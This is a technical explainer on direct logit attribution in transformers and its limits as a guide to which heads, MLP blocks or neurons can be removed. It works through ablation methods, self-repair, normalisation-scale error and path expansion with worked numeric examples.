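# Direct logit attribution as a way to find redundant transformer components

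## Transformers, logits and what makes a component redundant

Direct logit attribution (DLA) is a technique for analysing transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models. A transformer gives every candidate for the next token of a text a score, called a logit, and DLA splits a token's logit into a sum of contributions from the separate parts of the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms that trained networks have learned, mostly use DLA to find the parts that push a model towards a given answer. DLA could also help identify redundant parts, since a part whose contribution is close to zero looks like one the model could do without. Deleting such parts would make the model smaller and cheaper to run.

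Whether that inference is sound depends on how the parts interact, so it helps to follow one prompt through the network.

### From prompt to probabilities

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and many experiments on DLA use it.

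The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in an embedding matrix and gets a vector, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, which the model keeps at each token position. Later layers read the stream, compute an output from it and add that output back. At any depth, the stream therefore equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) based their account of how transformers work on this fact in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

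GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between positions. Each of its twelve attention heads computes weights over the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted sum of what it reads there, and adds a linear projection of that sum to the stream at the current position. In the example, a few heads in the later layers attend from the last word, "to", back to "Mary" and copy the name forward. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that these "name mover" heads placed an average attention weight of 0.58 on the correct name across 500 prompts of this type.

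The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each output of the nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron. The MLP's output is the sum of each neuron's activation times a fixed vector for that neuron, so each neuron also adds its own term to the stream. "Component" means anything that adds its output to the stream in this way: the embedding, a head, an MLP layer or a neuron.

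After the last layer, the stream at the final position is

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{l}\sum_{h} a^{l,h} + \sum_{l} m^{l},$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding, $a^{l,h}$ the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m^l$ the output of the MLP in layer $l$. Two steps remain before the logits. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scaling and shift. Some newer models, Llama 2 among them, use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The divisor, or normalisation scale, depends on all the components together, so removing one component slightly rescales the share of every other. The model then multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary, and the product is one logit per token. A final function, softmax, exponentiates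 the logits and divides by their total to give probabilities.

Because matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, the logits are a sum of component terms when the normalisation scale is held fixed. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this decomposition in full, and DLA consists of reading off its terms.

### Why heads count as separate terms

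The additivity of heads is not obvious from the usual way of programming an attention block. The code joins the result vectors of all the heads, $r^1$ to $r^H$, end to end, and multiplies the long vector by a single output matrix $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that cutting $W_O$ into blocks, one for each head, gives the same answer:

$$\begin{bmatrix} r^1 & \cdots & r^H \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 \\ \vdots \\ W_O^H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h} r^h W_O^h .$$

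Each head thus has its own output matrix and its own term in the residual stream. Heads in the same layer run in parallel on the same input, so deleting one does not change the outputs of the others. However, the MLP that follows and every head in later layers take the whole sum as input, so a change in one term can change what any of them computes.

### The logit difference

Logits are meaningful only relative to each other, because adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. A head that raised every logit by two would look important if judged by a single logit, without affecting the probabilities. Researchers therefore usually use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer, here "Mary" minus "John".

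The subtraction also narrows the measurement to the task. Zhang and Nanda imagine a head that raises the logits of all names. This head helps the model predict that a name comes next, but it doesn't help it choose between Mary and John, so its contribution cancels in the logit difference.

The same contribution to a logit can change the probability by very different amounts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component which adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Probabilities can also hide components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, a changed prompt had cut the probability of the original answer to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head's normal output could lower it by at most another 0.03. The probability measure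 detected only one of the two heads known to push against the correct name, while the logit difference detected both.

Accuracy is an even cruder measure, because it registers only whether the top answer changes. If two heads each add 1.5 to the logit difference and nothing else contributes, deleting one halves the difference but leaves accuracy perfect. Judged by accuracy, that head looks redundant, even though it supplies half of the logit difference. The logit difference can also rise just because the wrong answer's logit fell, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits as well.

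### Three ways to remove a component

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something else and measuring what changes. When the experimenter recomputes everything downstream, the change in the model's output is the component's total effect. This includes a direct effect, which passes straight from the component to the logits, and an indirect effect, which passes through later components that use the ablated component's output. The measured effect depends heavily on what replaces the original output.

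Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. It shows what the remaining network does when the component adds nothing, which is also what happens when an engineer deletes a head without replacing it. Interpretability researchers tend to distrust it as a measure of importance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that zero need not be a neutral value for a component. If a head writes nearly the same vector on every input, later layers come to depend on that vector during training, and zeroing it may do great damage even though the head carries almost no information.

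Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes the component's response to the particular input, so the experiment measures how much that response matters. The head with the constant output would count as redundant under this test, because its output already equals its average. An engineer can also use mean ablation to remove a component, because adding a stored constant vector takes almost no compute.

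Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produced on a different input. This shows what breaks when the component carries the wrong information, but the result depends on which other input is used. For example, if the second prompt is the same sentence with different names, a head that signals "a name comes next" produces much the same output on both prompts, so swapping the outputs doesn't show what the model would lose without that head.

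Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that all these methods should estimate the best performance the model could have reached without the component. They distinguish deletion, the loss of information that the component carried, from spoofing, the harm done when the replacement gives later layers misleading or inconsistent input. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant vector that hurts the model least, and call this optimal ablation. On the Mary-and-John task, optimal ablation of the median head or MLP block in GPT-2 small hurt performance only 11.1% as much as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation, and 17.7% as much as resampling. The measured damage from removing a component can therefore be about nine times larger under one method than another, so any claim of redundancy has to state the method that produced it.

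### Four reasons why removal may cost little

A component is redundant when removing it and leaving the others in place only slightly reduces the model's performance on a stated set of inputs. Quite different internal arrangements can make a component redundant.

The simplest reason a component may be redundant is that it is inactive on the prompt. A head that helps continue numbered lists, for example, contributes nothing to a sentence about Mary and John. Removing it does no harm there, but may badly damage the model's predictions on a text full of lists. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that ablation results apply only to the distribution of prompts tested.

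Two components may also do the same work at the same time, so that either alone is enough to produce the outcome. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability methods built on single interventions systematically miss these causes. Each cause appears to have no effect because the other still produces the outcome.

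In self-repair, a backup component contributes little until an earlier component is ablated. When the earlier component's usual signal is missing from the residual stream, the backup writes more than it otherwise would. The repair is generally partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on this "Hydra effect" in which the backup restored about 0.7 of the ablated component's contribution, leaving about 0.3 of the original effect visible.

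Cancellation, or erasure, is the least intuitive of the four. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear space in the residual stream by reading what an earlier component wrote and writing its negative. They suggest this happens because space in the stream is scarce, since a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. If a later head completely erases an earlier head's output, and nothing in between has used it, removing the earlier head doesn't change the model's final output, because the later head then has nothing to erase and writes nothing.

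Mueller discusses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall with the same structure. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survives because of the ducking and ducks because of the boulder, but would also have survived without the boulder. Removing only the ducking would kill the hiker, and removing only the head that does the erasing would leave the other head's output in place. Removing that other head has little effect only if the eraser responds to its output. If two heads happen to write opposite vectors without either reading the other, removing one leaves the other's vector uncancelled.

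### Removing one and removing both

Suppose heads A and B both detect that "Mary" is the right name, and each adds one unit of a "choose Mary" signal to the residual stream. A later MLP layer reads this signal, but the unembedding does not. The MLP layer produces a logit difference of 3 whenever the signal is one unit or more, and 0 when there is no signal.

| Heads removed | Signal in the stream | Logit difference |
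|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 |
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Tested singly, both heads are redundant. Removing both destroys the behaviour. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measure this kind of mismatch with an interaction term. If $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the changes from removing each head alone and $\delta_{AB}$ the change from removing both, then

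$$I_{AB} = \delta_{AB} - \delta_A - \delta_B .$$

In the table, $I_{AB} = 3 - 0 - 0 = 3$. If each head had written 1.5 directly to the logit difference and nothing downstream had changed in response to a removal, removing either head would have lowered the logit difference by 1.5, and the interaction would have been zero.

Whether a component is redundant depends on the inputs as well as on the other components in the model. On a second set of prompts, where A writes nothing, B is indispensable even though the model hasn't changed. Deleting A makes B indispensable on the first set too. Components that are individually safe to remove are therefore not necessarily safe to remove together.

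Gong and colleagues report redundancy in GPT-2 small. Ablating its three main name movers lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. When they ablated the name movers and the backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. The degree of overlap varies between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines vision-language models when an image conflicts with what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together flipped many answers, and for 85.5% of those, ablating any one head alone did not flip the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%. These percentages are weaker evidence of redundancy than the GPT-2 result because they count only changed answers. Single ablations still moved the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points, and many small effects that simply add up can produce the same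 pattern if none is large enough to change the answer alone.

Heads A and B in the table have direct contributions of zero, because only the MLP writes anything that the unembedding turns into a preference for Mary. A head that does nothing also has a direct contribution of zero. Gong and colleagues prove a related result for backups: a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same output derivative and the same single-ablation effect in the intact model, although the backup becomes important once the primary heads are removed. They prove only that such exact matches can exist, so how often they occur in trained models remains an open question. To use direct contributions in practice, we need to know when a small one does mean that removing the component does little harm, on which inputs, and with how much of the rest of the model still in place.

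## How direct logit attribution works and what it predicts about removal

DLA holds the normalisation scale fixed so that each logit is a sum with one term per component. This sum is exact for a single run of the model. Using a component's term to predict the effect of removing it requires further assumptions, which often fail.

### Splitting a logit into terms

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation by which GPT-2's final LayerNorm divides the stream. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, note that an analyst can merge everything except the division into the neighbouring weights. Let $u_t$ be the unembedding column for token $t$ after this merging. The logit of $t$ is then

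$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{u_t\cdot x_{\text{final}}}{\sigma} + b_t = \frac{u_t\cdot x_0}{\sigma}+\sum_{l}\sum_h \frac{u_t\cdot a^{l,h}}{\sigma}+\sum_l\frac{u_t\cdot m^l}{\sigma}+b_t ,$$

where $b_t$ comes from LayerNorm's learned shift and is the same on every prompt. (GPT-2's attention blocks also add a fixed bias vector, which gets a term of its own.) Each dot product measures how far a component's output points in the direction that raises the score of $t$. A component can write a very long vector and still contribute nothing, if the vector is at right angles to $u_t$.

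The same projection works for larger and smaller parts of the network:

| Part | Contribution to the logit of $t$ |
|---|---|
| Attention block in layer $l$ | $\sum_h u_t\cdot a^{l,h}/\sigma$ |
| MLP block in layer $l$ | $u_t\cdot m^{l}/\sigma$ |
| Head $h$ in layer $l$ | $u_t\cdot a^{l,h}/\sigma$ |
| Source token $j$, through head $h$ | $\alpha_j\, u_t\cdot (v_j W_O^h)/\sigma$ |
| Neuron $i$ | $f_i\, u_t\cdot w_i/\sigma$ |

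Here $\alpha_j$ is the head's attention weight on position $j$, $v_j$ is the vector the head computes from the stream at that position, and $W_O^h$ is the head's output matrix. Summing over all source tokens gives the head's contribution. For a neuron, $f_i$ is the activation and $w_i$ is the fixed vector that the activation multiplies.

For a logit difference, the difference of two unembedding columns replaces the single column. The contribution of a component with output $c$ is

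$$D(c) = \frac{(u_t-u_{t'})\cdot c}{\sigma}.$$

With "Mary" as $t$ and "John" as $t'$, $D(c)$ is the amount that the component adds directly to the model's preference for Mary.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives an example of such a sum. The model has one layer and no normalisation, so the split is exact. The model correctly predicts the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE", but no single path through the network ranks "E" first. The embedding contributes most to " Mrs", the attention block to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION". "E" wins because all three paths give it a fairly high score. A component may therefore help even if its highest-scoring token looks absurd, so an analyst should look at its contribution to the correct token.

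The sum does not hold for every output. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) left two Gemma-4 models out of a comparison because they apply a nonlinear cap after the unembedding. DLA can still split the score before the cap, but the terms do not add up to the score after it. Softmax causes the same problem for probabilities. *IG-Lens* (2026) instead assigns each layer the change in the token's probability between the stream before the layer and the stream after it. These shares add up exactly to the total change in probability. However, each share measures what a layer adds to the layers before it, whereas deleting a layer leaves the later ones in place, so an exact split of the probability is not necessarily a better guide to removal.

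### From the logit lens to single components

DLA grew out of the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. The lens normalises the residual stream after an intermediate layer and multiplies it by the unembedding, skipping the remaining layers. In the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, the resulting predictions gradually approached the final one and often came close to it well before the last layer. One exception was a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", where the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers.

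The post gives two reasons why the lens produces readable results. Each layer adds to its input, so there is little reason for the coordinates to change between layers. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes to the stream over one big change. Neither reason guarantees readable results, because a network could compute the same function while rotating its vectors between layers, and the lens would then fail.

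DLA works even when intermediate states aren't readable. Every component's output is part of the final sum, so its product with the unembedding is a term of the logit. But if later layers translate that output into another direction before it affects the prediction, the result counts as those layers' contribution, and the component that supplied the information may get a term close to zero.

If the logit lens used the final scale $\sigma$ at every depth, the change in its reading across a layer would equal the layer's direct contribution, as measured by DLA. But the lens normalises each intermediate state by its own scale, so the difference between two readings also includes a change of scale. In May 2021, nostalgebraist added a notebook that explored the contributions of attention and MLP blocks within each layer. Later that year, Elhage and colleagues multiplied out small attention-only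 transformers into a sum over all routes from the input tokens to the logits, a method they call path expansion. They left out normalisation, arguing that it can be merged into the adjacent weights "up to a variable scaling". DLA can be understood as grouping these routes by their last component and giving that component all the credit. If a late head copies an early head's output, the early head therefore gets no credit for the copied output.

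Other researchers have replaced the plain unembedding with a fitted lens, which first transforms an intermediate state using a map estimated from a body of text. The map can reflect what later layers typically do with a state, which DLA ignores, but the results can depend heavily on the text. He et al. fitted the Jacobian lens on English and on Chinese text for the model Ministral-3-8B. At one layer, the two versions gave different top tokens for every prompt, whereas versions fitted on different samples of the same language differed on at most 10% of prompts. DLA involves no fitting, so its results depend only on the model and the prompts.

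### Ranking components by their contributions

To look for redundant components with DLA, an analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts, each with a right answer and a wrong one.
2. Run the model once on each prompt and store the output of every component at the final position, together with $\sigma$.
3. Multiply each output by the difference of the two unembedding columns and divide by $\sigma$.
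4. Average each component's contributions over the prompts.
5. Sort the components, and treat those closest to zero as candidates for removal.

DLA is attractive because it takes much less compute than ablation. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, so ablating each one separately takes 156 extra runs per prompt. Ablating each of its 36,864 neurons would take another 36,864. DLA computes the direct contributions of all these components to the logits from a single run, plus some multiplication.

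The choice of prompts strongly affects which components appear important. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last token of a short string, with examples in the prompt indicating which. In models that saw mostly copy-last prompts early in training, the second attention block contributed strongly to the right answer on copy-first prompts, while the second MLP block contributed most on copy-last prompts. Consistent with these contributions, mean ablation of the attention block reduced accuracy to 2.06% on copy-first prompts but left it at 99.1% on copy-last prompts.

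On an even mixture of the two tasks, average accuracy after the ablation would be about 51%, which describes neither task. Averaging the direct contribution over the mixture would also blur the difference between them. The attention block was active on copy-last prompts too. When Bruijns and colleagues ran the model on a prompt with the wrong task's examples and restored part of the block's normal input, they recovered some of the copy-last performance. The block was dispensable for that task as measured by accuracy, which may not change when losses are small.

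### Why averages can hide a component

Another weakness of step 4 is that positive and negative contributions cancel. Suppose a head always adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" relative to "John", and each name is right on half of the prompts. Its contribution to the right name's logit relative to the wrong one's is +2 when "Mary" is right and −2 when "John" is right, so the average is zero.

Although the head's average contribution is zero, removing it can more than triple the loss or cut it to less than a third, depending on the rest of the model. If we consider only the two names, the training loss for a logit difference $D$ is $\ln(1+e^{-D})$. Suppose the other components produce a difference of 3 in favour of the right name on every prompt. With the head, the difference is 5 when Mary is right and 1 when John is right, and the average loss is 0.160. Without it, the difference is always 3 and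 the loss falls to 0.049. Now suppose the other components favour John, producing a difference of 1 when Mary is right and 5 when John is right. The head changes both to 3, so removing it raises the loss from 0.049 to 0.160.

Averaging absolute values would reveal that the head is doing something, but would not distinguish between these two cases. Turner and colleagues handle this by measuring two quantities for each "virtual weight" in their one-layer model, meaning each direct connection from, say, an input token to a logit. *Helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when they remove the weight, so it is negative for a harmful weight. *Effectiveness* measures how much the weight changes the output distribution, in either direction. They estimate it as

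$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where $a$ lists the weight's contributions to all the logits on input $x$, and the variance weights each token by its output probability $p$. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect the variance, and contributions to very improbable tokens barely affect it. The measure therefore avoids two common ways of overrating a component.

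A single weight typically helped on some tokens and hurt on others, so establishing the sign of its average effect took a lot of data. Effectiveness still worked well for choosing weights to remove. Deleting the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss), and deleting 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Ranking weights by raw size did far worse. This is encouraging for the idea that weak effects on the output indicate redundancy, but the setting is an easy one, with a single layer and no normalisation. Also, virtual weights are products of the model's matrices, so deleting one does not correspond to any edit of the original parameters.

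### Matching the attribution to the ablation

The plain contribution $D(c)$ corresponds to zero ablation, because it compares the component's output with a vector of zeros. For any other replacement $c^*$, the change in the stream is $c^*-c$, and the matching prediction for the logit difference is

$$\text{predicted change} = -\frac{(u_t-u_{t'})\cdot(c-c^*)}{\sigma}.$$

In mean ablation, $c^*$ is the component's average output $\bar c$. Subtracting $\bar c$ from the output before projecting it therefore gives the direct contribution that mean ablation removes. A head that writes the same vector on every prompt may have a direct contribution of 1.5 before the subtraction, but it has a contribution of zero after it.

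Centring can make the average in step 4 uninformative. If every prompt uses the same pair of answer tokens in the same order and $\sigma$ hardly varies, each component's centred contributions average to about zero, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The analyst then needs the average absolute value or the standard deviation. If the right answer alternates between Mary and John, the direction $u_t-u_{t'}$ changes sign when the answer changes, and a head that copies the correct name keeps a positive average.

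### What changes when a component disappears

*Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) shows with a short derivation that the method leaves out a head's indirect effect on the logits. Ignoring normalisation, Wendler writes the logits as $W_U(a + R(a))$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding, $a$ is a head's output and $R(a)$ stands for the computation that follows. He calls $W_U a$ the direct effect and $W_U R(a)$ the indirect effect. Deleting the head removes $W_U a$, but the later components still run, so $W_U R(a)$ is replaced by $W_U R(0)$. The indirect effect therefore changes by $W_U(R(0)-R(a))$. We can't calculate this change by projecting stored outputs, because the normal run never computes $R(0)$.

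Normalisation adds another source of change. Let $x$ be the final stream, $s(x)$ its normalisation scale, $c$ the deleted output, $r$ the total change in what later components write, and $u=u_t-u_{t'}$. The logit difference then changes by

$$\underbrace{-\frac{u\cdot c}{s(x)}}_{\text{direct loss}} + \underbrace{u\cdot(x-c)\left[\frac{1}{s(x-c)}-\frac{1}{s(x)}\right]}_{\text{rescaling}} + \underbrace{\frac{u\cdot(x-c+r)}{s(x-c+r)}-\frac{u\cdot(x-c)}{s(x-c)}}_{\text{response of later components}} .$$

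DLA measures the direct loss and nothing else.

A model with a three-dimensional residual stream shows how much this can matter. It uses RMSNorm with no learned gain, and the logit difference is the first coordinate of the normalised stream. The components write the vectors in the table below, which sum to $(3, 0, 4)$. The scale is $\sqrt{(9+0+16)/3}=2.887$, so the logit difference is $3/2.887=1.039$. The last two columns show what happens when we delete one component and the others keep writing the same vectors.

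| Component | Output | Direct contribution | Logit difference after deletion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 1, 0) | 0.173 | 0.898 | −0.141 |
| Head A | (2, 0, 1) | 0.693 | 0.548 | −0.491 |
| Head B | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 1.643 | +0.604 |
| MLP | (0.5, −1, 0) | 0.173 | 0.898 | −0.141 |

Head B has a direct contribution of zero, but deleting it changes the logit difference more than any other deletion. Without B the stream is $(3, 0, 1)$ and the scale falls to 1.826, so the same first coordinate yields a logit difference 1.58 times as large. The deletion looks like an improvement on this prompt, but it would enlarge the error on a prompt where the wrong answer has the higher logit. B affects the model's confidence but not which answer has the higher logit, and some neurons in trained models work similarly.

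Deleting head A lowers the logit by 0.491, whereas DLA predicts 0.693. The deletion subtracts 2 from the first coordinate but also lowers the scale, which raises the total of the remaining contributions from 0.346 to 0.548.

So far the MLP has written the same vector whichever component was removed. Suppose instead that it writes $(2, -1, 0)$ when A is removed, which is a case of self-repair. The final stream becomes $(2.5, 0, 3)$ and the logit difference is 1.109, slightly higher than in the intact model. Losing A's direct contribution changes the logit difference by −0.693, the rescaling adds 0.201 and the MLP's response adds 0.561. Head A has the largest direct contribution of the four components, so a DLA ranking would put it last among the candidates for deletion, but removing it does not reduce the logit difference.

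Later components can also make a removal more damaging than DLA predicts. The two heads whose "choose Mary" signal only an MLP could use had no direct contribution, so the whole effect of removing both came through the MLP. The post *an adversarial example for direct logit attribution* describes the reverse case, in which later components erase a component's large direct contribution.

A head's direct contribution is also zero if it writes only at positions before the last word. The logits at the last word depend on the residual stream at that position, so the sum has no term for what a head writes at an earlier position. That information affects the prediction only if a later attention head moves it. In the Mary-and-John prompt, a head that works only at the second "John", for example by marking it as a repeated name, has a direct contribution of exactly zero at the final position, even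 if later heads rely heavily on the mark.

### How large the scale error is in GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues measured how much error the fixed scale introduces in a real model. They computed the exact direct effect of each head by subtracting its output $c$ from the final stream $x$ and normalising again:

$$\text{DE}(c) = \text{LN}(x)\,W_U - \text{LN}(x-c)\,W_U ,$$

where LN is the final LayerNorm. This covers both the direct loss and the rescaling, while later components keep their original outputs. They compared it with DLA and reported the average absolute discrepancy as a percentage of the average absolute direct effect:

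$$\text{error} = \frac{\sum_i |\text{DLA}_i-\text{DE}_i|}{\sum_i|\text{DE}_i|}\times 100\% .$$

In the three-dimensional example, this error would be 63%, mostly because of head B.

For the heads of GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the error was 49.07% (95% confidence interval 29.92% to 66.10%). The team had also removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 by replacing the standard deviation in one normalisation step after another with a fixed average value, fine-tuning the model between replacements so that it could adapt. In the resulting model the error was 0.00%, as the algebra requires. A control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm had an error of 57.85%, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the improvement. Removing LayerNorm increased the loss of GPT-2 small on held-out web text by 0.067 compared with the control, and that of GPT-2 XL by 0.025.

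An error of about half is surprising, given that each head supplies only a small part of the stream. With RMSNorm in $d$ dimensions, deleting $c$ changes the squared scale to

$$s(x-c)^2 = s(x)^2 - \frac{2\,x\cdot c-\lVert c\rVert^2}{d},$$

and LayerNorm behaves in the same way once the means are gone. For a small $c$ the change is tiny, but it multiplies everything that remains in the logit. If the rest of the logit amounts to 50, a scale that falls by 1% adds about 0.5, which can easily exceed the head's own contribution.

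This also limits what the 49% figure means for a redundancy ranking. Baroni and colleagues measured the logit of the correct next token, and a change of scale affects a single logit differently from a logit difference. If all the logits share a large offset, rescaling changes each logit a lot but changes their differences much less. The error for logit differences could therefore be quite different. The figure is also an average in which heads with large effects count most, so it doesn't show how often a head with a small direct contribution has a large direct effect. A simple correction factor won't help, because the team found no consistent proportional relationship between the two measures.

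### The response of later components

Removing LayerNorm makes DLA an exact measure of the direct effect, but later components can still respond to a deletion. A second experiment by Baroni and colleagues suggests that this remaining problem is substantial. They tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its value from another prompt and recomputing everything after it. Many researchers had blamed LayerNorm for this method's errors. On 480 Mary-and-John prompts, however, the estimates were no more accurate in the model without LayerNorm than in the fine-tuned control, with an average improvement per layer of −0.026 and a standard deviation of 0.082. The errors must come largely from other nonlinear steps, such as those in the attention and MLP blocks. Attribution patching is a different method from DLA, but its errors here are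 in estimating how later components respond, which DLA doesn't attempt to do.

The later a component is in the model, the fewer blocks can change their output when it is removed. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow the last MLP block, so in a GPT-2 without LayerNorm, zero-ablating that block subtracts exactly its direct contribution from the logits. In GPT-2 small, one block follows a head in the last layer, and 23 follow a head in the first. A small direct contribution is therefore much weaker evidence of redundancy for an early head than for a late one.

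## Attention-only models in the transformer circuits framework

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, which make it much easier to analyse how later components respond. Apart from normalisation, the only nonlinear step before the logits is the softmax that turns attention scores into attention weights. If the attention weights are held fixed, every logit is a linear function of the input tokens, and we can write out exactly what a later head does with an earlier head's output.

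### From layers to paths

A transformer with no layers embeds the current token and then unembeds it. Its logits are $W_U W_E t$, where $t$ is a vector with a 1 in the current token's place and 0 elsewhere, $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. At best, such a model learns how often each token follows the current one.

An attention layer adds one term for each head. Leaving out normalisation, the logits at position $i$ are

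$$\underbrace{W_U W_E\,t_i}_{\text{direct path}} + \sum_h\sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\;W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\,t_j .$$

Here $A^h_{ij}$ is head $h$'s attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. The matrix $W_{OV}^h$ is the product of the head's value and output matrices, so it maps the residual stream at the source position to what the head writes.

The direct path depends only on the current token. In larger models it often covers pairs that general grammatical rules don't predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". A head's term links an earlier source token, the current token and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram. The current token changes the source's effect on the logits only by changing how much attention the source gets. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep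 … at mind". In one of their one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads seemed mainly to copy, raising the logit of whichever token they attended to.

In a two-layer model, the second-layer heads read the first layer's outputs as well as the embedding. Multiplying out the layers gives

$$W_U W_E\,t_i + \sum_{h}\sum_j A^h_{ij}\,W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\,t_j + \sum_{h_1,h_2}\sum_j (A^{h_2}A^{h_1})_{ij}\,W_U W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}W_E\,t_j ,$$

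where $h$ runs over the heads of both layers, $h_1$ over the first layer and $h_2$ over the second. In the last sum, head $h_2$ moves something that $h_1$ has already moved. Elhage and colleagues call each such pair a virtual head, because it has its own attention pattern, $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$, and its own output–value matrix, $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. Two heads that each attend to the previous token form a virtual head that attends two tokens back. More elaborate pairs could, for example, find the subject of the previous clause.

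A two-layer model with twelve heads per layer has one direct path, 24 single-head terms and 144 virtual heads, for a total of $13^2 = 169$ groups of paths. A twelve-layer model with the same number of heads per layer would have $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion.

### How direct logit attribution groups the paths

When Elhage and colleagues show what a head does on a piece of text, they display its "logit effect" on the next token,

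$$(W_U W_O^h r^h)_{\text{next}},$$

where $r^h$ is the weighted sum of value vectors that the head computes at the current position. This is the head's direct contribution to a single logit, as DLA defines it, without the division by the normalisation scale.

A second-layer head computes $r^h$ from a stream that already contains the first layer's outputs, so its direct contribution is its own single-head term plus every virtual head that ends in it. A first-layer head's direct contribution is only its single-head term. If attention patterns stay fixed, removing a head removes every path that runs through it. DLA therefore gives the exact effect of removing a second-layer head, but for a first-layer head it omits the virtual heads that start there.

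For example, take a model with one head in each layer, P and then Q, whose paths contribute to the logit difference as follows.

| Path | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Direct path | 0.5 |
| P alone | 0.1 |
| Q alone | 1.0 |
| Virtual head: P, then Q | 0.8 |

DLA assigns 0.1 to P and 1.8 to Q. Removing Q lowers the logit by the same 1.8, but removing P lowers it by 0.9, nine times its direct contribution. Removing both lowers it by 1.9, which is less than the sum of the two separate losses because each of those includes the virtual head's contribution. The interaction term is −0.8, whereas it is positive for heads that back each other up. If Q is removed first, removing P lowers the logit by only another 0.1.

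If the virtual head contributed −0.1 instead, Q would exactly erase P's direct contribution, and removing P would change nothing. The "memory management" that Elhage and colleagues suspected in larger models would look like this if a head did the erasing.

### Withholding paths one order at a time

The contributions of individual virtual heads may all be small and still add up to something important. Elhage and colleagues therefore measured their combined effect. They couldn't simply set an activation to zero, because a virtual head exists only as a term in the expanded equation, and computing every term separately would be very slow. Instead, they ran the ordinary model several times:

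1. Run the model normally and save every head's attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the stream in its place. Only the direct path reaches the logits. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the same patterns, adding the outputs saved in run 2. In that run the heads could read only the embedding, so the logits now contain the direct path and the single-head terms. Record the loss and save the new outputs.
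4. Run it once more, adding the outputs saved in run 3. The second-layer heads had access to the first layer's outputs in that run, so the logits now include the virtual heads as well.

In a two-layer model, run 4 includes every term in the sum, so it gives the original loss. The drop in loss from run 2 to run 3 is the marginal effect of the single-head terms, and the drop from run 3 to run 4 is the marginal effect of the virtual heads. Each extra layer requires one more run.

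Elhage and colleagues found that the virtual heads had only a small marginal effect in the two-layer model they analysed. When they split the single-head terms by layer, the second-layer terms mattered most. They concluded that anyone trying to understand such a model should focus on the direct path and the individual heads, especially those in the second layer.

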